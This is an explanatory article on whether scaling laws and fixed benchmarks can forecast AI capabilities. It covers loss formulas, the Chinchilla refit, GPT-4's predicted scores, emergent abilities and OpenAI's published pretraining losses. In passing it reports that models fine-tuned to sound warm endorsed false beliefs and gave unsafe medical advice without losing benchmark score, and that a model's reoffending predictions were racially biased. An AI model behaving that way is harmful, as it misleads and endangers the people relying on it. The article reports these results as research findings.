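# Can Fixed Benchmarks and Scaling Trends Forecast What AI Systems Will Be Able to Do?

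## What it means to forecast an AI capability

Forecasting an artificial intelligence (AI) capability means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Most forecasts start from measurements of past systems, such as a model's error on text or its score on an exam. The forecaster fits a curve to the measurements and reads off a later point. Companies, governments and investors act on these forecasts, often well before the systems exist. Researchers disagree about how much these curves can predict.

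Much of that disagreement stems from a puzzle described by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They studied large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue any text they receive. They observed that a model's overall error falls smoothly as developers add computation, data and size, so a developer can estimate it before paying for the training run. But specific abilities appear without warning, people can type anything into the finished system, and the reply is hard to predict even when the question stays the same.

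Arithmetic shows most plainly how performance on one task can jump while a model's overall performance improves gradually. OpenAI built its 2020 model GPT-3 in several sizes, measured by their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Extending the trend from the small versions alone would have predicted accuracy near zero for the largest. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. One task is likewise a small part of everything a model can produce. They did not claim to know when or why the jumps happen. Their impression, which they called anecdotal, was that jumps affect a minority of tasks but are not especially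 rare.

The question began there, with models that are now several generations old. Later sections bring the evidence up to date.

### Training, testing and fitting a curve

Developers make a language model in stages, the first and most expensive of which is pre-training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this across a large share of the text on the public internet takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more.

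The standard measure of progress at this stage is the loss, which is the model's average surprise per token on text it has not seen. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a surprise of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. A lower loss therefore means better predictions.

In post-training, which follows pre-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward it for good outputs. They may then connect it to a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions, and let it use more computation on each answer by writing out intermediate steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys published evidence, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It reports that by 2025 gains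 came increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. A forecaster who tracks only pre-training computation will miss these gains.

Loss measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to find out whether a model can do chemistry or repair software. A benchmark is fixed if its tasks and scoring rule were settled before the systems to be forecast existed. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, and random guessing scores 25%. The smaller versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher scored under 30%, while the full version scored 60%.

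A benchmark records behaviour, meaning what a system did in one setting with one set of prompts and tools. People usually want to know about capability, meaning what a system can do with good prompting, suitable equipment and enough computation, whether or not anyone has tried it. Benchmark results can understate or overstate capability. Bengio and colleagues recount that general-purpose models became much better at adding large numbers once users asked them to work step by step, although the models themselves had not changed. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, and it is very hard to show with confidence that a model *cannot* do something dangerous.

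In the opposite case, a model's conduct changes while its score stays good. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of the scores could have given no hint of the errors.

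Fitting a curve means choosing a formula with a few free constants and setting those constants so that the curve passes as close as possible to the measured points. Extending the curve means evaluating the same formula where nobody has measured yet, which assumes that whatever produced the pattern will continue to produce it. The formulas fitted to training loss, known as scaling laws, have held across six orders of magnitude of model size. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless class them as empirical patterns that may break down beyond the range observed so far.

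A trend can end even after holding for decades. The speed of passenger aircraft climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because of practical limits. An engineer who extrapolated from the data in the 1950s would have forecast speeds for the 1970s that were too high.

### From computation to useful work

A forecast that starts with computation and ends with something an employer would notice requires several curves, each depending on the one before.

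A full forecast begins by predicting loss from computation, where the fit is best. The next step is to predict the score on a particular test, called a downstream score, from the loss. This can go wrong, as in the addition example, where the loss improves steadily while the score stays near zero and then jumps. Since any single test is narrow and the best systems eventually get nearly full marks, forecasters also combine many tests into one number per model and plot that number over time. The last step is to predict performance on real work from the combined trend. Some forecasts skip the early steps and start from scores over time, which avoids the problems of loss but doesn't explain why the trend should continue.

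The last step has the least data to support it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model that gets 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. They add that real-world impacts would remain highly uncertain even if benchmark scores were easy to predict, because the link between those scores and real performance is so poorly understood. Their example from business is GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI discontinued even though its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws.

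### What a forecast may claim

Forecasts also differ in what they predict. Some predict a level on a known scale, such as a score of 80% on a given mathematics test by the end of next year. These are easy to check if the test is still in use. Others predict performance in real work, for instance that a system will handle a junior programmer's tasks well enough for a firm to depend on it. To support this kind of forecast, the forecaster needs the same trend in test scores plus an argument that the test resembles the job. A forecast may also predict that a capability nobody had listed will appear, and it is not obvious what the forecaster should plot in that case.

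A child's height chart illustrates the difference. Suppose a girl is 104 centimetres tall at age four, 116 at six and 128 at eight. Estimating her height at seven is interpolation. The answer, about 122, lies between two measurements and is unlikely to be far off. Estimating her height at nine is extrapolation on a known scale. The same straight line gives 134, which is probably close. At thirty it gives 260, which is far too high because people stop growing, and the three measurements don't show when. Whether she will be any good at basketball depends partly on her height and partly on things nobody measured. Whether she will start writing songs at fifteen is a question about a new kind of behaviour. Measuring her height more precisely would not help answer it, and someone would have to think of songwriting before they could ask.

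Most forecasts about the most advanced AI extrapolate on a known scale. They almost never interpolate, because the systems of interest lie beyond the range already measured. Such extrapolation is useful, but people often mistake its successes for evidence about new behaviours.

Ganguli and colleagues gave two examples of behaviour that no one had listed in advance. In the first, the makers of AI Dungeon, a text-based adventure game, had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, so a product with one apparent purpose gave them access to everything GPT-3 could do. In the second, an experiment, the researchers had language models of increasing size predict whether defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, based on their records. They chose this task because they believe no one should use a language model for it, and because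 developers had not built the models with it in mind.

The models predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as poorly as existing software. Accuracy rose with model size and reached 63% for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that others had already criticised as inaccurate and racially biased, reached 66%. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model falsely predicted reoffending for Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Ganguli and colleagues stressed that the ability to perform the task at all had emerged along with the bias.

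Researchers already knew to test addition, but the trend on small models was misleading. Accuracy at predicting reoffending improved with model size, so a curve might have forecast it, but nobody had thought to plot one. Better curve-fitting could help with the first problem but not the second. Ganguli and colleagues therefore asked for tools that search for new capabilities, for example by trying many prompts, alongside fixed datasets that measure the known ones.

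### Who relies on the forecasts

Developers use forecasts to decide what to build and which safeguards to have ready. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, in which a company typically commits to apply certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. The protections must be ready by the time a model reaches that level, and some take long to prepare. If a company forecasts too low, it may have a model that it cannot safely release, or may release it without noticing that it has reached that level. A company that forecasts too high pays for safeguards early and delays its products, and may lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

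Governments have to write laws for AI systems that the drafters have never seen, because major legislation usually takes years to draft and bring into force, while the best systems improve from month to month. Some rules already rely on an implicit forecast. They attach duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, on the assumption that this amount is a fair guide to what a model can do. Developers can now improve performance by using more computation when a model is run instead of when it is trained, so Bengio and colleagues warn that such thresholds may become less effective.

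Investors have the most direct interest in the curves. Scaling laws "de-risk" large models, in the words of Ganguli and colleagues, because a company can spend a known sum and expect a roughly known improvement, which is unusual in research. The sums have since grown. Bengio and colleagues put the computation cost of one leading training run at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation. Investors lose that money if the models improve but don't bring in revenue. Their expectations also affect the trend itself, which was not true to the same degree in aircraft engineering. Computation has grown about fivefold a year partly because investors expect the trend to continue, and growth will slow if they stop expecting it. If forecasts are too low, chip factories may not be ready when they are needed, because each takes three to five years to build.

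Bengio and colleagues think policymakers have to avoid both underestimating capabilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to technical advances that never lead to practical applications. The first edition of their survey, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), describes a case of underestimation in a note on results that arrived between the end of writing in early December 2024 and publication in January. OpenAI's model o3 had broken through on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. In the terms used above, the experts had been wrong about a level on a known scale. The note also cautioned that there was no public information yet about what o3 could do in the real world, so its ability to do real work remained an open question.

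In an official assessment of evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or stops, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically. They illustrate this range with four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the slowest, the AI systems of 2030 quickly do tasks that take people hours, but remain unreliable and need a good deal of human support. In the second, they are useful assistants that still struggle to learn new skills. In the third, recent progress continues and they complete many professional computer-based tasks that would take a person a month. In the fastest, they match or surpass humans across cognitive work. Bengio and colleagues find little agreement among experts on which path is most likely, and consider it essential to plan for several at once.

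## Predicting training loss from compute

The relationship between compute and training loss is the most reliable part of a capability forecast. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, training data and compute, with some of these trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a simple power law, every tenfold increase in the input cuts the loss by the same percentage.

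Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to use more computation held up less well. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it over the course of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on smaller amounts of text look less effective than it was.

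### The formula and a worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss of all their models with one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can be certain whether a letter will begin "Dear Anna" or "Dear Tom". A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

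The fit gave E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. To test their conclusions, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.3392 gives about 4,770, so the penalty for limited model size is 406.4 divided by 4,770, or 0.085. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.2849 gives about 2,890, so the penalty for limited data is 410.7 divided by 2,890, or 0.142. Adding both penalties to the floor of 1.6934 gives a predicted loss of 1.92. Researchers often report e raised to the power of the loss, which they call perplexity, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Chinchilla's predicted perplexity is about 6.8, which means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

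DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same amount of computation as Chinchilla. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.97, which is worse than Chinchilla's even though Gopher is four times as large. The real models ranked in the same order, with Chinchilla predicting text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of text that ranges from legal opinions to film subtitles.

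Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For any computation budget, a developer can therefore choose the N and D that minimize predicted loss, which gives a curve of loss against computation alone. Returns diminish as models and datasets grow. With these constants, halving the size penalty requires a model nearly eight times as large, and halving the data penalty requires about eleven times as much text.

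### How an error in the floor grows

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. They recovered 245 of the training runs from the coloured dots in a published graph, set aside five outliers, and got different constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658). The original team confirmed that the constants differed because they had averaged the errors over their runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values. This mistake also made their results look far too certain. They had reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs the best model size, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

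Putting the same models into both formulas shows where the difference matters.

| Training run | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 | 0.00 |
| Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 times Chinchilla's computation, split evenly between size and text | 1.77 | 1.86 | 0.09 |
| Unlimited size and text (the floor) | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.12 |

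For the small model, which lies well inside the range of the data, the two formulas agree to the second decimal place. The original fit's floor is too low, but its larger data penalty offsets the error. Both penalties shrink as models grow, so they offset less and less of the error in the floor, and eventually none of it. At Chinchilla's size, the formulas already disagree by as much as the predicted gain from replacing Gopher with Chinchilla. A forecaster who looked only at the small runs would have had almost no reason to prefer one set of constants to the other.

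The mistake also affected the recommended amount of training data. The original constants implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, but Chinchilla itself was trained on 20, the ratio that the team's other two methods supported. The corrected constants also give about 20. The new estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03.

Leaving the floor out distorts the fit more. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a public family of language models, with and without a floor. Without one, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two and the squared error grew almost tenfold. On logarithmic axes, a power law with a floor bends away from the straight line researchers often draw, but the bend is hard to see until the models are large.

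### Testing the curve on larger runs

A good fit to past runs is weak evidence that a scaling law will hold for larger ones. A stricter test is to fit the law's constants on small runs, predict the loss of a much larger run, and then train the large model to check the prediction.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting L(C) = aC^b + c to the losses of smaller models. Here C is the training computation, c is the loss floor, and a and b are constants, with b negative so that loss falls as computation grows. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the smaller models were trained by the same methods with as little as one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using its partial results, and it matched the final loss with high accuracy. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own codebase, which had been kept out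 of the training data. Outsiders must rely on OpenAI's account of the order of events. Still, this was a real out-of-sample test that extrapolated far beyond the smaller models' computation. The report also attempted to predict a coding score, which was harder.

The condition "by the same methods" matters because a change in training data, architecture or learning-rate schedule can change the curve's constants. If it does, the old curve no longer describes the models being built.

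Even with the methods held constant, the standard formula becomes less accurate the further it extrapolates. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reanalyzed DeepMind's runs and found that the formula described them well when fitted to all of them. When it was fitted to the smaller runs and tested on the larger ones, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. *Skaling* (2026) reports the same decline. On one collection of runs, the formula had an R² of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit, yet its error far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. In another comparison, the ratio was above six.

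*Skaling* proposes a replacement formula, which roughly halved the error inside the range on that first collection. Far outside the range, it was barely better than the old one (2.32 against 2.46). When both formulas were fitted to a different selection of the runs, the new one was much more accurate far outside the range, so the choice of formula can matter a great deal. Two formulas can fit the available data equally well and still give different predictions for the runs a forecaster cares about. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed a version of this in their own results, where lines fitted to the smallest runs and to the largest implied different optimal models.

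### The doubts of 2024 and what followed

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, objected to extending these curves at all. They argued that a trendline contains no sign that it is about to flatten. Aircraft speeds stopped rising, and so later did processor clock speeds, in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much and brought too little benefit. Language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none. They also pointed out that scaling laws cover only perplexity, whereas users care about new abilities, for which no comparable law exists.

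They expected a shortage of text to be one of the obstacles. They estimated that even transcribing all of YouTube would add far fewer tokens than the 15 trillion Meta had already used to train Llama 3. If training text stayed at 15 trillion tokens, then under the formula the limited data would still add about 0.07 to the loss with the original constants, or 0.03 with the corrected ones, however large the model became.

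For a while events seemed to support them. Late in 2024 the press reported that companies were no longer getting enough in return for larger pre-training runs. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in early 2025, and GPT-5 then used less pre-training computation than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) offered two explanations consistent with the scaling laws: developers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance, and they were short of specialised chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 of these chips at the start of 2025. A run that kept to the old trend would have used at least 200,000 of them, probably for months, when the company also needed them for experiments and for serving its users.

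So the forecast could fail even if the loss formula behind it was sound, because the forecast also assumed that somebody would pay for the next training run. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this point when they called further scaling a business decision. Their suggestion that the gains might already be over looks less accurate, judging by figures that OpenAI released two years later.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

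In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the losses of the company's base models (models that have been pre-trained but not trained further) from GPT-3.5 onward, which companies usually keep secret. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI held out of training. The losses are lower than Chinchilla's because code is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

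| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | unknown |

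The probabilities are geometric means calculated from the losses. Pachocki argues that these seemingly modest improvements came with large gains in capability. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. After it upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76, the model began to solve, one after another, questions that staff had long thought about. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks deep learning research could see a comparable burst of discoveries as soon as 2027.

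Pachocki also argues that loss stays useful for longer than benchmarks do. Models had largely saturated the tests of the GPT-3 era by the time of GPT-4, and it would make little sense to give GPT-3 most modern tests. Loss on a fixed text remains useful at least until models approach the lowest achievable loss. He would like developers to publish their models' loss and to agree on limits to development that refer to it.

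In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of all 13 models against release date. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to the window Pachocki describes would take about three years at the earlier rate and about half a year at the later one.

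Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computation, and in smaller part to AI systems helping with the work. That makes the graph a poor test of the scaling formula, which predicts loss from model size and data for one set of methods but doesn't predict when a company will find better methods or buy more chips. A forecaster who extended the calendar trend from the end of 2025 would have missed the acceleration, and one who extended the growth of earlier GPT models would have missed the pause before it.

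### Objections to the measure

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. The first is that losses are hard to compare between companies, because developers train on different mixtures of data, test on different texts, and use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Taylor and McCoy point out in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that different tokenizers alone create systematic differences in perplexity. Suppose a model's total surprise over a file is 900. The loss per token is 0.90 if the tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, but about 0.95 if it cuts the file into 950 longer tokens, although the model has predicted the file equally well.

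This affects OpenAI's own series as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected replies to the essay in his newsletter, reports a concern that the figures may not account for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If they don't, and the new tokens are longer, the series understates how much the models improved at that point. Dividing the total surprise by the number of bytes in the file, instead of the number of tokens, would fix this. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested doing so in future comparisons. He didn't need to for the present one, because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

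The philosopher Toby Ord has a more basic worry, which Mowshowitz paraphrases as a concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small. Models could get better at predicting a small sample of one company's code for reasons that have little to do with general ability, for instance if newer training data happened to contain more code in a similar style. Microsoft's result is some evidence against that explanation, since another company's model reached a similar loss on the same text. That evidence is limited, though, because the model's loss of 0.819 lies above the steepest part of the fall. Measuring the same 13 models on a second text, preferably ordinary prose, would settle much of the question.

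The graph also leaves out everything developers do after pre-training. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 lie close together on the graph despite being almost three years apart. The two systems are clearly different in use. Models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in capability, which weakens any attempt to infer abilities from loss.

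Pachocki says that nobody knows the inherent entropy of the test text, which sets a floor on the loss, and expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that floor. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only about an eighth if it were 0.30. Even a small change in the estimated floor can matter. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) fitted a floor of 0.317 per byte to a different set of recent text, on which the best model it measured, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334. Lowering that floor to 0.30 would double the model's remaining avoidable loss.

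Lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity when the other is more confident than its accuracy justifies. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 99.9% has a higher loss, 0.69, because confident errors add heavily to the loss.

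The largest gap is in knowing which abilities a given loss will bring, and Pachocki and his critics mostly agree on this. He stresses that it was not clear in advance that these capabilities would appear at these losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses. Mowshowitz questions whether the fall in loss caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki matched losses to abilities only after the abilities had appeared. He names no abilities for the 0.68 to 0.70 window, and he warns that "we may not be testing for them today".

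## Predicting test scores from training loss

A developer needs more than a future model's predicted loss to know whether the model will pass a chemistry exam, so forecasters fit a second curve that relates loss to the score on a particular test.

### Two curves in a row

Forecasters usually start by predicting a larger model's loss from its compute budget, using a scaling law fitted to small models. This loss can be measured on held-out text or on the correct answers to the test questions; the second is closer to what the test measures. They then fit a curve relating loss to score for models that have already been tested, and use it to convert the predicted loss into a predicted score. Meta forecast Llama 3's scores on multiple-choice tests this way, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues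 at Apple, 2025).

The second curve is S-shaped because scores have a floor and a ceiling. Poor models score about what guessing would give, and very good ones approach full marks. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SuperValid*, write it as:

Score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(α(L − β)))

L is the loss, γ is the score from guessing, β is the loss at which a model is halfway between guessing and full marks, and α sets how steep the curve is. On an invented test with four options per question, γ is 0.25. If β is 1.0 and α is 10, a model scores 29% at a loss of 1.3, 45% at 1.1, 80% at 0.9, and 96% at 0.7. Each step lowers the loss by 0.2, but the middle step adds about 35 points and the other two add about 17 each.

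Errors in the predicted loss matter most where the curve is steep. Near the midpoint of this curve, an error of 0.05 changes the predicted score by about nine points, while at a loss of 0.7 it changes the predicted score by about two. The predicted losses from the previous section's two fits of the Chinchilla formula differ by 0.05 at Chinchilla's own size.

The flat part causes a worse problem. If all the small models score about 25%, countless combinations of α and β fit their scores equally well, and the data don't show when, or whether, larger models will improve. The method only works once the scores of some available models have begun to rise.

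### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score

OpenAI made the best-known successful forecast of a test score by predicting performance directly from training computation, without using the loss. The test was HumanEval, a set of problems that require a model to write short functions in the programming language Python. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It registered its predictions before training finished and used only information available before training began.

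OpenAI chose an unusual measure. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work, and OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems. Going from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred adds less than a percentage point to an ordinary score. On a logarithmic scale it is as large a step as going from one in ten to success every time. Slow improvement at the bottom, which an ordinary score hides, therefore becomes visible. OpenAI found that this average roughly followed a power law:

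−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is the training computation, and α and k are positive constants (this α is unrelated to the steepness above).

The company set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. For the third-easiest group, which the report shows in a graph, the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

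This was a real forecast over a large gap in computation, but its scope was narrow. To estimate very low pass rates, OpenAI restricted the analysis to problems that every model had solved at least once in many attempts, so the small models could already solve each one occasionally. The forecast did not cover whether larger models would solve problems that no small model had ever solved.

A correct forecast of the average logarithm of the pass rate also doesn't determine the ordinary score. Suppose a group contains two problems. A model that passes one 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time has the same average logarithm as a model that passes both 30% of the time, but the first model's ordinary score is 50% and the second's is 30%. OpenAI's method did not directly predict GPT-4's overall score of 67% on HumanEval.

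OpenAI also reported a trend that would have misled a forecaster. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize had collected tasks on which larger models did worse, but GPT-4 reversed the decline on one of them, Hindsight Neglect. OpenAI concluded that some capabilities remained hard to predict. It planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large runs and hoped the rest of the field would do the same.

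### Are sudden abilities real?

OpenAI's forecast required small models to have at least a little skill, and researchers disagree about how often that condition fails. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues documented emergent abilities, which are nearly absent in smaller models and appear in larger ones even though the extrapolated trend does not show them. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that these abilities are hard to predict because performance looks the same across the smaller scales.

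Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that a jump in scores can come from the choice of metric, or from a test with too few samples to register rare successes. To illustrate the first cause, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the marker accepts it only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

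| Accuracy per token | Surprise per token | Ten-token answer fully right | Hundred-token answer fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | about 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 37% |

The model improves steadily on single tokens, but its scores on ten-token answers climb steeply, and its scores on hundred-token answers show no visible improvement until the last row. Neither pattern requires a new mechanism inside the model.

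A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 50% accuracy per token, the model gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand right. On a test of 100 questions with one attempt each, it would score zero about nine times out of ten. A researcher would record no ability, although a few thousand attempts would have revealed some.

This explanation shows how gradual improvement can produce a jump in scores, but the jump can still matter because users often need the whole answer to be correct. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. For someone who depends on the result, the ability does arrive over a short stretch of the curve, even if the per-token figures were improving gradually beforehand.

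It also makes forecasting possible but not easy, because the forecaster has to know which finer measure to track and predict it very precisely. If per-token accuracy turns out to be 0.94 instead of 0.95, the success rate on ten-token answers drops from 60% to 54%. On hundred-token answers, a drop in per-token accuracy from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers the success rate from 37% to 13%. Long tasks therefore need more precise forecasts than short ones, and they are usually the ones people care about.

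Other researchers doubt that a better metric removes every jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, accept that changing the metric sometimes helps, but cite work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which some breakthroughs stayed "stubbornly emergent". Du and colleagues (2024) claim that a model's scores become predictable only after its pre-training loss drops below a certain threshold. If so, the jump reflects a real change in how performance depends on loss, and results from models above the threshold are little help in predicting the scores of models below it.

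The two sides are partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden rise in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. A forecaster needs to know whether anyone could have predicted the rise from the measurements available beforehand, and that depends on the task. For most of HumanEval, the rise was predictable because OpenAI had a suitable metric and could run many attempts per problem.

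### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, although they ought to be easier. The answer is a single choice, so small errors don't multiply, and the model's probability for the right option is available even when it picks the wrong one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated the difficulty in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They examined five model families on twelve well-known benchmarks and followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score.

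On a multiple-choice question, a language model assigns probability to everything that could come next, including text that is not among the options. The scorer first takes the probability of the correct option. It then discards everything that is not an option and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It gives a mark if the correct option has the highest probability. Loss depends only on the correct option's probability before rescaling, while the mark also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

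Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the correct option on a four-option question. It gets the question right if it splits the other 0.6 evenly among the wrong options, since each gets only 0.2, but gets it wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

A larger model can even score worse than a smaller one while assigning more probability to the correct answer. For example, a small model might give the correct option 0.30 and no wrong option more than 0.10, with the remaining probability on text outside the options. A larger model might give the correct option 0.40 but also have learned that one wrong option sounds plausible, and give that option 0.45. The loss on the correct answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the score on the question drops from one to zero.

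Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly models' results on each question correlated with their training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probability over the available options reduced that share to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

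These results complicate the advice to replace all-or-nothing marks with smoother measures. The Brier score, a smoother measure that penalises a model according to how far its probabilities lie from the correct answer, was no more predictable than the rescaled probabilities. This is because the rescaling had already brought in the wrong options, and a smoother metric can't recover the information lost in that step.

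Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct one, so the gains and losses may not cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for each wrong option on each question. This might work, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers leave open whether the trends would extrapolate.

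### How many tasks follow a regular curve?

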